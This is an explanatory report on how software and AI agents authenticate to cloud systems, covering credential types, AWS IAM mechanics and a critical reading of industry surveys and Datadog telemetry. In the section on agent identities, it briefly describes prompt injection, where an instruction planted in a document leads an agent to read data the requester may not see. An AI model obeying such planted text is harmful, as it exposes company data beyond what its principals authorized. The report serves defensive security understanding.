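# How companies let software and AI agents log in to cloud systems, and the security risks

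## What does a program use to log in to a cloud system?

A credential is anything a person or program presents to prove its identity to a computer system, such as a password, key or token. Companies run much of their software on cloud systems, which are computers, databases and file storage that they rent from providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google and use over a network. A program that needs a file from that storage sends a request through an application programming interface (API), and the provider refuses nearly every request that lacks a valid credential. People log in with a password and sometimes a code from a phone, but programs often run with nobody there to enter these, so providers offer other credentials for them. The industry calls the accounts, keys and tokens that software uses "non-human identities".

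Many of these credentials are static, or long-lived, meaning they stay valid until someone changes or revokes them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, still issues static keys, but its *Manage access keys for IAM users* calls users who have them "an account security risk". AWS advises customers to use short-lived credentials instead, which a provider issues on request and which expire automatically, usually within minutes or hours. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on other systems, now log in to the same cloud systems with the same kinds of credentials.

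### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what they may do. On Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), a service called Identity and Access Management (IAM) does both. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, IAM first matches the credential to a "principal", which is a user, role or application that the customer's account trusts. It then compares the details of the request (the action, the file or machine concerned, the network address, the time) with the customer's policies, which are documents listing what each principal may do. IAM denies the request unless a policy explicitly allows it, and a policy that explicitly denies the action overrides any that allow it.

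A credential establishes only identity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates identity from authorization because they fail in different ways. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for the action it is about to take. A company can therefore replace all its weak credentials without fixing its authorization problems.

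### From passwords to workload identities

The password is the oldest of these credentials. Someone sets it, the program keeps a copy in its settings, and it works until someone changes it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for giving programs limited access to an account, lists the problems with giving an outside program your own password. The program has to store the password, typically in readable text. It can reach far more of the owner's data than it needs. The owner can shut out one program only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. A break-in at any one program exposes everything the password protects.

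An API key is a fixed string that the provider generates and the program sends with each request. A company can create a separate key for each program and cancel one without affecting the others. The key is usually stored in a settings file or, against good practice, in the program's own code. Most API keys are bearer credentials, which means that anyone who has the key can use it without further proof of identity.

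Amazon's version, the access key, consists of an ID that names the key and a secret that goes with it. AWS shows the secret only once, when the customer creates the key, and notes that its standard credentials file stores keys in plain text. Each user can have at most two keys, which is enough for rotation, the practice of replacing a credential with a new one and disabling the old one. The administrator creates a second key, moves the program over to it and then deactivates the first. Revocation is also manual, and AWS directs administrators to the user's security page to do it. AWS says these keys "never expire", so a key works until someone disables it. Their IDs begin with AKIA, while those of temporary keys begin with ASIA.

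A service account is an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. An administrator creates it, gives it permissions and eventually deletes it. Programs can log in to service accounts in different ways. On Google's cloud, a customer can create a key for the account, and that key does not expire, according to a 2023 post by Datadog, a company that sells cloud monitoring and security software. The customer can also attach the account to a virtual machine, a rented computer that exists in software, so that no one needs to store a key. Microsoft's Azure offers a similar choice between a stored secret and what it calls a managed identity. On Amazon's cloud, IAM users and roles serve the same purpose as service accounts. An account used by several programs or agents is called a shared service account, and all their actions appear under a single name.

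OAuth tokens were created so that people would not have to share their passwords with programs. In Hardt's example, a person wants a printing service to fetch photos from a photo-sharing site. The person logs in at an authorization server that the site trusts and approves the access. The server then gives the printing service an access token, a string that stands for "a specific scope, lifetime, and other access attributes". The printing service never sees the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion to Hardt's document with the same main title, shows a typical server reply, which contains an access token good for 3,600 seconds and a refresh token. When the access token expires, the program sends the refresh token to the authorization server, the only place it should be sent, and receives a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one.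 OAuth 2.0 sets no expiry for refresh tokens, so a thief who has one may be able to get new access tokens long after the first has expired, although many servers also ask the program to identify itself.

A program can also use OAuth with no person involved, by presenting its own name and secret to the authorization server. The access tokens it gets back may be short-lived, but the secret it uses to get them is often a long-lived static credential.

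Revoking a token does not always stop it from working immediately. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires servers that follow the standard to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens, because services check tokens in different ways. Some look up the token with the issuer each time, so a revoked token fails at once. Others read the permissions from the token itself, which carries the issuer's signature, without contacting the issuer. Unless the issuer has another way to notify these services, they accept a revoked token until it expires, which is one argument for making access tokens expire soon.

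With a workload identity, the platform that runs a program also confirms the program's identity. The platform can identify the machine or container it started, so it can give the program running there an identity and matching short-lived credentials. The company then has no secret to store. Amazon's roles work this way for programs on its virtual machines. SPIFFE, an open standard, does the same across different kinds of infrastructure. It provides identity documents that the receiving service can check cryptographically and that the system replaces automatically. A program running elsewhere can often use keyless authentication, exchanging a signed statement of its identity for a short-lived credential, usually through the OpenID Connect standard.

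A workload identity proves to a service which process is calling, but not what that process will do next. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes this as authenticating the container and not the content. The gap is modest for an ordinary program, whose developers fixed its behaviour in advance, but wider for an agent.

### Lifetime, scope and sharing

The damage someone can do with a stolen or leaked credential depends on how long it lasts, what it allows, and whether one holder or many use it. What a credential allows is called its scope, the set of actions and resources it covers. The rule of least privilege limits scope by giving an identity only the access its task needs. Datadog gives the example of a virtual machine that reads files from one storage bucket (Amazon's term for a named container of files) and should therefore have access only to that bucket.

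It is easy to run these together, and to assume that a short-lived credential must also be a limited one. It need not be. An administrator can create a static key that does nothing except read one bucket, and can equally create a role with control of the whole account, whose credentials last an hour. The second is the more dangerous thing to lose for that hour. On Amazon's cloud the two settings sit in different places. AWS lets a role's credentials last from 15 minutes up to a maximum that the administrator sets, with one hour as the default when a program requests them directly. Scope comes from the role's policies. The program can attach a further "session policy" when it asks for credentials, and the result is the overlap of the two:

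*what the session may do = what the role allows ∩ what the session policy allows*

A session policy can therefore only limit which of the role's permissions the program gets. Without one, the program gets all of them, however short the session.

Programs can share a short-lived credential just as they can share a static key. According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, every application on a virtual machine can use the credentials that Amazon supplies to that machine. A log that records only the role does not show which of those applications used them.

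Scope is the hardest of the three to judge, because a permission can allow more than its name suggests. Judging it requires tracing what each permission leads to, whereas an expiry time is a single number. Datadog describes a ready-made Amazon policy that appears to cover only AWS Marketplace, Amazon's software shop, but also lets its holder launch a virtual machine and assign it a more powerful role. Through that machine, the holder can take over the entire account.

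### Reading one file with a fixed key and with a role

Suppose a company has a small program that reads one sales file every night from S3, Amazon's storage service. In the older arrangement, an administrator creates a user for the program, writes a policy that lets it read one bucket, creates an access key and copies both parts of the key into a file on the machine. AWS requires each request to carry a signature, which the program's software calculates from the secret and details of the request. The program sends the signature but not the secret, unlike a program with a simple API key, which sends the key itself. Amazon repeats the calculation, and if the signatures match, it accepts that the request comes from this user. IAM then checks the policies and finds one that allows the read, and S3 returns the file.

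The signature protects a request in transit. Someone who intercepts the request does not learn the secret, cannot alter the signed parts without invalidating the signature, and in most cases has only five minutes from the request's time stamp before AWS refuses it. The signature does not protect against a thief who copies the credentials file, which contains both parts of the key in plain text. The thief can sign new requests for anything the policy allows, from any computer unless the company has restricted where requests may come from. Access lasts until someone notices and deactivates the key. AWS warns that a customer who gives a key away may be giving someone "permanent access".

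In the newer arrangement, the administrator writes the same policy, attaches it to a role and attaches the role to the virtual machine. The machine has no credentials file. Instead, Amazon's software on the machine requests credentials from a local address, the instance metadata service. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* shows a sample reply containing a key ID, a secret, a session token and an expiry time. The program signs its request as before, adds the session token and receives the same file. Amazon makes new credentials available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, so nobody has to replace them by hand.

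A thief who copies that reply has the key ID, the secret and the session token, and needs all three. These credentials work away from the machine, and AWS explains how to use them from outside to test policies. They carry the same permissions as the fixed key would, so the sales file is no safer while they last. However, they are temporary, and AWS will not extend them beyond their original expiry. An intruder who can still reach the metadata service can collect the next set. For example, AWS says that software on the machine that fetches web addresses for outsiders, such as a proxy, may expose the credentials if the customer is careless.

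An administrator can stop a thief from using stolen temporary credentials before they expire by removing the credentials' permissions. According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, the credentials "cannot be revoked" once issued, but IAM checks their permissions at every request. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that adds a policy to the role, denying all access to sessions created before the administrator presses it or within about 30 seconds afterward. The role's legitimate users also lose access until they obtain new credentials, so the more programs share a role, the more work the policy interrupts.

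A fixed key is simpler to revoke than a temporary credential, but someone has to know that the key has leaked and which programs depend on it. A temporary credential stops working when it expires, even if nobody has noticed a leak.

### Whose identity an AI agent uses

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) defines an agent as an AI system that acts on decisions a model makes as it runs, which excludes chatbots that only write text. South wrote the white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which publishes the OpenID Connect standard, and the identity company WorkOS contributed South's time to the work. To the storage service in the example above, an agent looks like any other program making a request. How much information the service can get about the request depends on which of four identities the agent presents.

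An agent may have its own identity. The company registers it, names an owner, gives it permissions and can switch it off without affecting anything else. South expects that companies will most likely use an "enhanced service account" in the near term, which is an ordinary program identity with added details such as the agent's model, provider and version. Microsoft and Okta, which sell identity software, already offer products for registering agents, though South notes that such systems do not yet work together well.

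More simply, the agent can use the identity of the workload it runs in. An agent on the virtual machine from the example would use that machine's role. The company then has no secret to store, but the identity belongs to the running process, which Otsuka and colleagues caution against confusing with the agent. One agent, meaning one set of instructions and tools, may run as thousands of processes at once, and two quite different agents on one machine may use the same role.

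A shared service account is one that several agents, or a mix of agents and older programs, use to log in. If the account reads a thousand customer files overnight, you can't tell from the account name in the log which agent read them. Revoking the account's credential also locks out every agent and program that uses it.

Finally, an agent can use a person's identity, through either impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the agent uses the person's password or login session, so the service treats it as that person. South reports that service logs often do not distinguish the agent's actions from the person's own. In delegation, the agent receives a token that names both the person who granted the authority and the agent using it, so the log can record both. OAuth's common token format already has a field for the agent's name. South treats delegation as the replacement for impersonation,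 but reports that typical agent set-ups do not yet support it.

None of the four shows whether the right person authorized a given action. Surapani and colleagues observe that the user who asked for the task, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. For example, if an employee with no right to see the sales file asks an agent to summarize it, the agent may decide to read the file, and the machine's role allows the read. The storage service receives a valid credential and a request for a permitted action, with nothing to show who asked for the summary. The same is true when an outsider plants the instruction in a document the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection.

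The table gives the usual arrangement for each type of credential. Administrators can change much of it, scope above all.

| Credential | Lifetime | Scope | One holder or many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Until someone changes it | Usually everything its owner can reach | Meant for one; each program that gets a copy adds a holder |
| API key, including Amazon's access key | Until someone deactivates it | Whatever the provider's settings or the customer's policies allow, from one bucket to a whole account | Either; copying it is easy |
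| Service account | The account lasts until someone deletes it; its credentials may be static or short-lived | The permissions that an administrator gives the account | Either; with many it is a shared service account |
| OAuth access token | Often short; 3,600 seconds in the standard's example | What the owner approved, or less | Issued to one program, but a bearer token works for anyone who has it |
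| OAuth refresh token | No expiry in the standard; often much longer than the access token | New access tokens with the same scope or a narrower one | Issued to one program |
| Workload identity, such as a role on a virtual machine | Credentials last minutes to hours, and the platform renews them | The role's policies, which can be as broad as a static key's | One machine or container, but every program on it may share the credentials |

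## What do surveys say about how AI agents log in, and how sound are they?

An outsider cannot see which credentials a company gives its AI agents, so most published figures come from surveys of the people who manage company systems. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of companies that let agents use shared credentials ranged from 21% to 69%. Much of that spread comes from questions that used similar terms for different things. Sellers of identity or security products paid for most of the surveys, and some helped write the questions.

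### Static keys and passwords

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit industry group, reported that 44% of organizations "use or plan to use" static API keys for their agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. The Alliance surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025, at organizations of various sizes. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, paid for the survey and co-wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts, who interpreted the data. In a post about the results, Strata Identity also gave a figure of 35% for shared service accounts.

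The three figures add up to 122%, so some respondents must have named more than one method. The share of companies that named at least one of the three could be anywhere from 44% to 100%. It would be 44% if every company that gave either of the other two answers also named API keys. Also, not every shared service account uses static credentials.

The 44% figure for static API keys counts organizations that plan to use them as well as those that already do, so it overstates how many used them for agents in production, meaning in regular use on real work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 40% of the organizations had agents in production, 31% were running pilots or tests, and 19% planned to deploy agents within a year. In a sample of 285, 44% is about 125 organizations and 40% is 114, so at least 11 of the 125 had no agents in production, even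 if all 114 used static API keys. The real number is probably higher, and some of the 125 may have had no agents at all.

Strata's summaries leave this out. Its post says 44% "use static API keys", and the report's download page, Strata Identity's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents starts with identity governance* (2026), says 44% "rely on" them. A reader of either would assume the figure describes current practice.

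Few public figures cover newer login methods. Help Net Security's *AI agents behave like users, but don't follow the same rules*, a news summary of the same survey, describes three as "less widely adopted" but gives no percentages. These are OpenID Connect, the SPIFFE standard for workload identities, and OAuth with PKCE, an addition that stops a thief from using an intercepted login code. The Alliance lists API keys, passwords and shared service accounts as the most common methods, so no single newer method can have exceeded 35%. More than 35% of companies could still use at least one newer method, since respondents could name several.

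Akeyless, which sells software for storing and issuing credentials, reported a much higher figure. Its *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* describes a 2026 survey of 400 IT and security leaders, run with MRA Research. Every organization surveyed used some form of "persistent" credential for its agents, and 45% also used short-lived ones. Akeyless counts API keys, static secrets, OAuth tokens and service accounts as persistent. This category is so broad that a result at or near 100% was likely whatever the companies were doing. It also doesn't show how common static credentials are, because OAuth access tokens and service account credentials can be short-lived.

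The 45% figure for short-lived credentials is more informative. Every company also reported persistent credentials, so those 45% use both kinds, at least as Akeyless defines them. Companies seem to add short-lived credentials to the ones they already have. Akeyless also reports that 94% of the organizations use AI agents. Unless Akeyless asked only those organizations about credentials, the other 6% reported credentials for agents they don't use.

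### Whose identity the agents use

In January 2026 the Alliance ran another survey, this time for Aembit, which sells access management for agents and other software. Aembit paid for it and helped write the questionnaire, and 228 IT and security professionals responded. Baron (2026), the lead author of the resulting report, gives the answers to a question about how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action:

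- 52% named an application or workload identity.
- 43% named a shared or generic service account.
- 36% named a dedicated identity for the agent.
- 31% named a human user's identity.
- 12% were unsure.

The question is better worded than the Strata survey's because it covers what happens when an agent acts and excludes plans. The answers add up to 174%, so many companies use more than one arrangement at once.

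The survey cannot support Baron's heading for this result, "Most AI Agents Do Not Operate as Distinct Identities—They Borrow One", because it counted organizations, not agents. A company with 200 agents that have their own identities and one old agent on a shared account belongs in both the 36% and the 43%. Counting this way also makes sharing look more common as companies add agents. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of using a shared account, independently of the others. A company with five agents then has about a 10% chance of having at least one agent on a shared account, and a company with 100 agents has about an 87% chance, although each agent is equally likely to share an account at either company.

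The 52% does not measure how many companies have stopped using static credentials for agents. An application identity can log in with or without a stored secret, and the survey question did not separate the two.

Another question in the same survey asked how an agent's access is typically determined. Only 11% named a shared or generic account, while 25% named predefined rules, 23% the permissions of the person making the request and 18% the agent's own permissions. All the reported answers add up to 97%, which suggests that each respondent could choose only one. Although the earlier question concerned identity and this one concerned access, part of the drop from 43% to 11% probably comes from asking for one typical arrangement instead of every arrangement in use.

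Okta's result seems low for the same reason. For *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), Okta surveyed 306 chief information security officers (CISOs) and other security executives with the research firm Apprize360 Intelligence, and finalized the answers in June 2026. It found that 21% use shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions to govern agents' access. About 25% treat agents exactly as they treat people, 20% leave the matter to whichever team deployed the agent, and 6% have no consistent approach. These add up to 72%, which would fit a question about each company's main approach. If so, the 21% would leave out companies that mostly do something else but have a few agents on a shared account. The answer also combines two problems, since a service account can have broad permissions without anyone sharing it.

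The highest figure for sharing, 69%, comes from *The agent security gap*, published by the technology news outlet VentureBeat. It is based on answers from 107 organizations with more than 100 employees in June 2026. Respondents could report more than one pattern. At 32% of the organizations, every agent has its own limited identity. At 48%, some agents do but many still share credentials. At 32%, agents mostly use shared API keys or credentials borrowed from people and service accounts. The last two groups overlap and together contain 74 organizations, or 69%. The figure therefore counts a company that has moved half its agents to separate identities the same as one that runs all of them on a single key.

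Some of these answers contradict each other. About 34 organizations (32%) said that every agent has its own identity, but elsewhere VentureBeat counts only 22 where that is so. About 12 organizations apparently said both that every agent has its own identity and that some agents share. VentureBeat calls the sample self-selected and good only for a "directional" reading. A short news item, *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials*, credits VentureBeat but gives neither the sample size nor these caveats. VentureBeat's *Agentic security*, a later report in the same series, puts sharing at nearly two thirds.

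The largest of the recent surveys comes from Postman, which sells tools for building and testing APIs. It covered nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives, Pogorelec (2026) reported in November in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*. About three in ten let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program that calls their APIs, and about a third give every agent its own identity. About four in ten have not worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents. The other surveys mostly don't include an answer for people who are still undecided, so these respondents may choose whichever method sounds familiar.

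In Postman's survey, 43.2% of companies that call themselves "API-first" let agents use ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that are not API-first at all. API-first means designing the API before the program around it. The API-first companies are also more likely to keep a list of their agents and to give every agent an identity. Pogorelec's explanation for the higher percentage is that these companies run many more agents, so more of the agents end up on borrowed keys. That fits the arithmetic above, where a company's chance of having at least one shared account rises with the number of agents.

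The surveys agree more closely on how many companies give agents separate identities, with 36% in Baron's report, 32% at VentureBeat and about a third at Postman. This is some evidence that the figures are roughly right, since the samples ranged from 107 to nearly 9,000 and the sponsors sell different things. But the agreement is weaker than it looks because Baron's 36% includes companies that use dedicated identities for only some of their agents, while the other two figures cover only companies that say every agent has one.

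### Can companies tell agents from people?

Baron's summary says that 68% of organizations "cannot clearly distinguish between human and AI agent activity". The survey found that 32% can do so "very clearly", and the 68% is everyone else, including any respondents who can tell the two apart fairly well.

In the same survey, 69% agreed that they can trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or to whoever started them (44% somewhat and 25% strongly). If Baron had counted only strong agreement here too, the result would have been that 75% cannot confidently trace what their agents do. The same answers can therefore produce a reassuring or an alarming headline, depending on whether those who agreed somewhat are counted.

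The two results do not necessarily conflict. When an agent uses an employee's login, the service's log may not distinguish between them, which is the problem South described. But the software that runs the agent may record who started the task, and the company could then use those records to trace the action.

Far fewer respondents in the Strata survey, 28%, said they could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system across all environments. The words "reliably" and "all environments" make this a strict question, and the 28% is close to the 25% who agreed strongly in the Aembit survey. The gap between 28% and 69% is probably due more to the stricter question than to any change between October and January.

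### How often companies replace credentials

Static credentials do less harm if companies rotate them often. In Baron's report, 33% of respondents did not know how often their organization rotates the credentials that agents use. Another 20% said continuously or at every use, 17% daily or weekly, 21% monthly or less often, and 9% rarely or never. Of those who gave a frequency, 55% said their organization rotates agents' credentials at least weekly, and 13% said rarely or never. That is a fairly good record if these respondents are typical, but they may not be, since a company that rotates credentials automatically is more likely to have someone who can say how often.

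The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, asked about all non-human identities, not only AI agents. Greene (2026), in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*, found that 8% of organizations rotate more than 75% of these identities' credentials every 90 days, and 59% rotate fewer than half. The survey covered over 500 security professionals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, and 15% of them did not know their rate. If these answers do not overlap, the remaining 18% or so rotate between half and three quarters.

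Based on these answers, the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) gives a headline figure of 92% for organizations that "fail to rotate the majority" of such credentials every 90 days. But that figure counts everyone outside the 8%, including those who did not know and those who rotate, say, 60% of their credentials, which is a majority. The figure that matches the quoted wording is 59%. Infosecurity Magazine then dropped "the majority" and wrote that 92% fail to rotate machine credentials on a 90-day cycle, which sounds as if they rotate none.

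A survey by Sophos, another security company, seems to contradict SANS. *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) covers 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries. Of these, 72% said their organizations "rotate/audit service accounts" and other non-human identities at least quarterly (11.1% continually, 23.1% weekly and 37.7% quarterly). In the SANS survey, only 8% rotate more than 75% of their credentials within about the same period.

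Both results can be true of the same company. Sophos's "rotate/audit" answer combines two activities, and a company can audit its accounts by reading through a list without changing any keys. Sophos also asked how often companies do this, while SANS asked what share of credentials it covers. A company that reviews all its accounts every quarter and replaces a tenth of the keys would be counted in both Sophos's 72% and SANS's 59%. Sophos's own headline uses a lower figure, saying that only 34% "regularly" rotate or audit, where "regularly" means at least weekly.

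### The surveys side by side

The table keeps each question close to the wording the publisher reported. It also includes a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates with Cequence Security, which sells security software. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* gives the survey's main results, which concern how much access agents have.

| Sponsor and source | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
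|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strata; Cloud Security Alliance | September and October 2025 | 285 IT and security professionals | Login methods that organizations "use or plan to use" for agents | 44% static API keys, 43% username and password, 35% shared service accounts |
| Aembit; Baron | January 2026 | 228 IT and security professionals | How an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts; several answers allowed | 52% application or workload identity, 43% shared account, 36% the agent's own, 31% a person's |
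| Several sponsors, with no role in the design; Greene | Published March 2026 | Over 500 security professionals, 85% of them in the United States | Share of all non-human credentials rotated every 90 days | 8% rotate more than three quarters, 59% fewer than half |
| Sophos | Published 2026 | 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries | How frequently the organization undertakes to "rotate/audit" service accounts and other non-human identities | 72% at least quarterly |
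| Akeyless | 2026 | 400 IT and security leaders | Kinds of credential in use for agents | 100% some "persistent" credential, 45% short-lived ones |
| Okta | June 2026 | 306 security executives in six countries | How the organization governs agents' identity and access | 21% shared credentials or broad service accounts |
| VentureBeat, no outside sponsor named | June 2026 | 107 organizations with more than 100 employees | Whether each agent has its own credentials or agents share them; several answers allowed | 69% some sharing, 32% a separate identity for every agent |
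| Postman; Pogorelec | Published November 2026 | Nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives | How the organization handles credentials and identity for agents | About 30% ordinary API credentials, about a third a separate identity for every agent, about 40% undecided |
| Cequence; TechFinitive | 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders | Whether agents have too much access, and how the organization grants it | 94% confident that they do not, 33% grant least privilege |

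### How far off could the 44% be?

A survey of 285 people will not match the whole population exactly, even if the researchers choose those people at random. The usual measure of this error is the 95% margin of error. For a share *p* among *n* respondents it is:

*margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

For Strata's 44% this gives:

*1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 285) ≈ 0.058*

The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which gives a range of 38% to 50%. If researchers drew many random samples of this size and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share. The same formula gives a margin of about 6 points for the 43% in the Aembit survey and about 9 points for VentureBeat's 69%.

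Chance could account for the whole increase in shared service accounts between the Alliance's surveys, from 35% in autumn 2025 to 43% in January 2026, because the margin of error for the difference between two samples of these sizes is about 8.5 points. The two surveys also asked different questions. VentureBeat's change, from 69% to nearly two thirds, is even smaller.

But the formula assumes a random sample, and none of these publishers describes one. People choose whether to answer a survey, and those who do may differ from those who don't in the very practice it measures. For example, a security manager who has just found many static keys may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about agents and credentials. If companies with static keys were twice as likely to respond as companies without them, a true share of 28% would show up as 44%, because 28 × 2 = 56, and 56 out of 56 + 72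 is 44%. If they were half as likely to respond, perhaps because they have nobody working on agent security, a true share of 61% would also show up as 44%.

These figures are only illustrations, because nobody knows the real response rates. A twofold difference in willingness to answer gives a range of 28% to 61%, nearly three times as wide as the range from random error. Increasing the sample to 28,500 responses would shrink the margin of error to about half a point, but it would not correct the bias caused by that difference in willingness.

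The surveys report very different shares of companies using agents, a sign that their samples differ. In the Strata survey, 40% had agents in production. Four months later, only 15% of respondents to the Aembit survey said that agents are not used in production environments. In Postman's results, reported in November 2026, a quarter of the responding organizations had agents calling their APIs in production. These gaps more plausibly reflect different respondents and different definitions of "agent" than a rough doubling of production use over the winter followed by a steep fall. The Alliance wrote that the answers to its question about the number of agents show confusion about what counts as an autonomous agent. SANS asked about "agentic AI or automations" that need credentials, a phrase that can include a script with no language model in it.

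The Aembit survey has a similar but smaller puzzle. In it, 18% of respondents said they use no AI agents, but only 15% said agents are not used in production, even though the second group should include everyone in the first. The 18% either skipped the later questions, which would leave about 187 respondents, or answered them about agents they do not have.

A survey's mix of countries also affects its results. In Okta's sample, 33% of respondents were in the United Kingdom, 25% in Japan and 14% in the United States, while 85% of the SANS sample was in the United States. Okta found that 84% of its American respondents were extremely or very worried about AI-driven breaches, compared with 57% overall. With the SANS mix of countries, Okta would probably have found more worry overall. But only about 43 of Okta's 306 respondents were American, so its results for single countries rest on very few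 answers.

Some surveys do not control who takes part. Anyone with the link can fill in *AI Agent Security & Identity*, a questionnaire for 2027 on SurveyMonkey. Its question about credentials is still clearer than most of those above. It asks how agents are authenticated "today", lists shared API keys separately from individual keys for each agent, and offers answers for companies that have no formal approach, have no agents or are not sure.

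### Who writes the questions

Strata, Aembit, Akeyless and Okta all sell products that replace static or shared credentials or help manage agents' identities, so they have a reason to want the problem to look large. This does not mean anyone invented answers, and the Alliance's analysts, not the sponsors, interpreted the two surveys it ran. Sponsors still have influence when they help decide what to ask and which answers to offer, and when they pick which number to advertise.

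The SurveyMonkey form, which names no sponsor, shows how an answer list can steer a result. One question asks respondents to pick the two biggest obstacles to better agent security from six options: missing tools for non-human identities, no clear owner, moving too fast to put proper tools in place, no budget, existing tools that handle agents badly, and a view that the risk is not yet significant. Three of the six are about tools, and there is no "other" option, so a company whose main obstacle is old software that accepts only passwords cannot say so. The publisher could accurately report that many respondents blamed their tools, even if the answer list had steered them to that choice.

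Agree-or-disagree questions have a different weakness, which is that people tend to agree. In Baron's report, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, 53% of them only somewhat. In the Cequence survey, 94% were confident that their own agents do not have too much access. The gap may be partly because people judge agents in general more harshly than their own. When the Cequence survey asked about practice, only 33% said they grant agents least privilege. The rest give them broad standing permissions, which they review periodically, rarely or never. Questions about what a company does are harder to answer with an opinion, so the 33% is better evidence than the 74% or the 94%.

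A survey can mislead even without a sponsor's influence. SANS says that its sponsors had no role in the design, data collection or analysis, but it still published the misleading 92%. VentureBeat names no outside sponsor and has the highest figure for sharing. Sponsorship is a reason to check how a company arrived at a number, but any publisher looking for a headline could make most of the errors in these reports.

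### What the respondents can know

Even with a random sample and neutral questions, the results would depend on what respondents know about their own systems, and they report knowing rather little. Only 47% of the security executives Okta surveyed were confident they could identify all the agents in their environment. In the Akeyless survey, 44% said they know where all the credentials used by agents are stored, and more than 80% said developers bypass the company's access controls. Postman's researchers caution that the executives in their API-first group may not see what their teams do day to day.

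Managers who answer these surveys can describe only the agents they know about. The agents they miss are likely to include ones that a developer set up in a hurry, and copying an API key into a settings file is a quick way to do that. These omissions would make the surveys understate the use of static credentials, while a greater willingness to respond among worried managers would make the surveys overstate it. The published results don't show which effect is larger. Records from cloud accounts, such as those that Datadog analyses, avoid this problem because they show the credentials that exist, whether or not a manager knows about them.

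## What do records from cloud accounts show?

Every year since 2022, Datadog has published a study of the cloud accounts that its customers monitor with its products. The latest, *State of Cloud Security* (2026), came out in November and covers thousands of organizations that use Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud. It uses telemetry, data that systems record automatically as they run, mostly from September 2026. On Amazon's cloud, a falling share of companies use static credentials for people's logins and for releasing software. But the remaining static keys are getting older on both Amazon's and Google's clouds.

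### How a log reveals the credential

Amazon's cloud keeps a log called CloudTrail. Its entries record an action, the identity that performed it and usually the ID of the access key used. For an action performed with a fixed access key, the entry shows a key ID starting with AKIA and the name of an IAM user. For one performed with a role, it shows a key ID starting with ASIA and the role's name. Datadog searches its customers' logs for identifiers like these.

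People leave similar traces when they log in to the AWS console, the website where a company manages its account. Datadog looks for events named "ConsoleLogin" and reads the full name of the identity. If the name contains "user/", the person logged in as an IAM user, an individual account inside AWS with its own password. If it contains "assumed-role/" or "federated-user/", the person used federated login, meaning they logged in through the company's central identity system and received a temporary AWS session. Datadog excludes logins by the root user, which comes with every AWS account and has full control of it.

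Logs show only the credentials that someone used. To find the age of keys, including unused ones, Datadog needs each account's list of keys and their creation dates.

### Passwords for people

In 2026, people at 37% of organizations logged in to the console as IAM users, down from 41% in 2025 and 45% in 2024. About half of these organizations (19% of the total) had no federated logins, and the rest (18% of the total) used both methods.

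One such login is enough to put a company in the 37%, so the share of people who log in this way could be much smaller. The trend is more reliable than the 37% figure because Datadog used the same search each year. The four-point drop is also larger than the three points or so that chance could easily produce between two random samples of 2,000 companies. If the share of companies keeps falling by four points a year, it will reach zero in about 2035.

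Datadog (2024) described this figure too broadly in a press release, which said that 46% of organizations were "using unmanaged users with long-lived credentials" (the 2026 edition gives 45% for the same year). The figure covers only console logins. It excludes a company whose staff all use federated login, even if its programs use hundreds of static keys. The share of organizations with static credentials of any kind is therefore probably much higher.

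### The age of access keys

Each large cloud has its own kind of static key for programs. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) lists access keys for Amazon's IAM users, keys for Google's service accounts, and keys for "app registrations", which represent programs in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system.

Among Amazon users with an active key, the share with one over three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. At Google it rose from about 17% to 29% over the same period. At Microsoft it peaked at about 17% in 2024 and fell to about 13% in 2026. In 2025, a Datadog vice president said the share had risen since 2024 in "every cloud environment" (SecurityBrief Australia, *Cloud security advances as ageing credentials put firms at risk*, 2025), but the 2026 chart does not support this for Microsoft.

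The share of keys that are old can rise even if the number of old keys does not. Suppose 100 users hold keys, and 20 of them have one over three years old. The company then moves 33 of the users with newer keys to roles and deletes their keys. The same 20 users now make up 30% of the remaining 67, although a third fewer users hold keys. Datadog publishes shares, not numbers of keys, so we cannot rule this out from its chart. Tafani-Dereeper, who works at Datadog, wrote in 2025 that organizations "continue to reduce long-lived cloud credentials", which fits this explanation.

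Companies are leaving the oldest keys in place. Yadi Narayana, a Datadog technology executive, says these credentials often stay hidden in older applications because teams fear disrupting critical services (quoted in Sugue, 2026, *Datadog flags fourfold rise in cloud vulnerabilities*).

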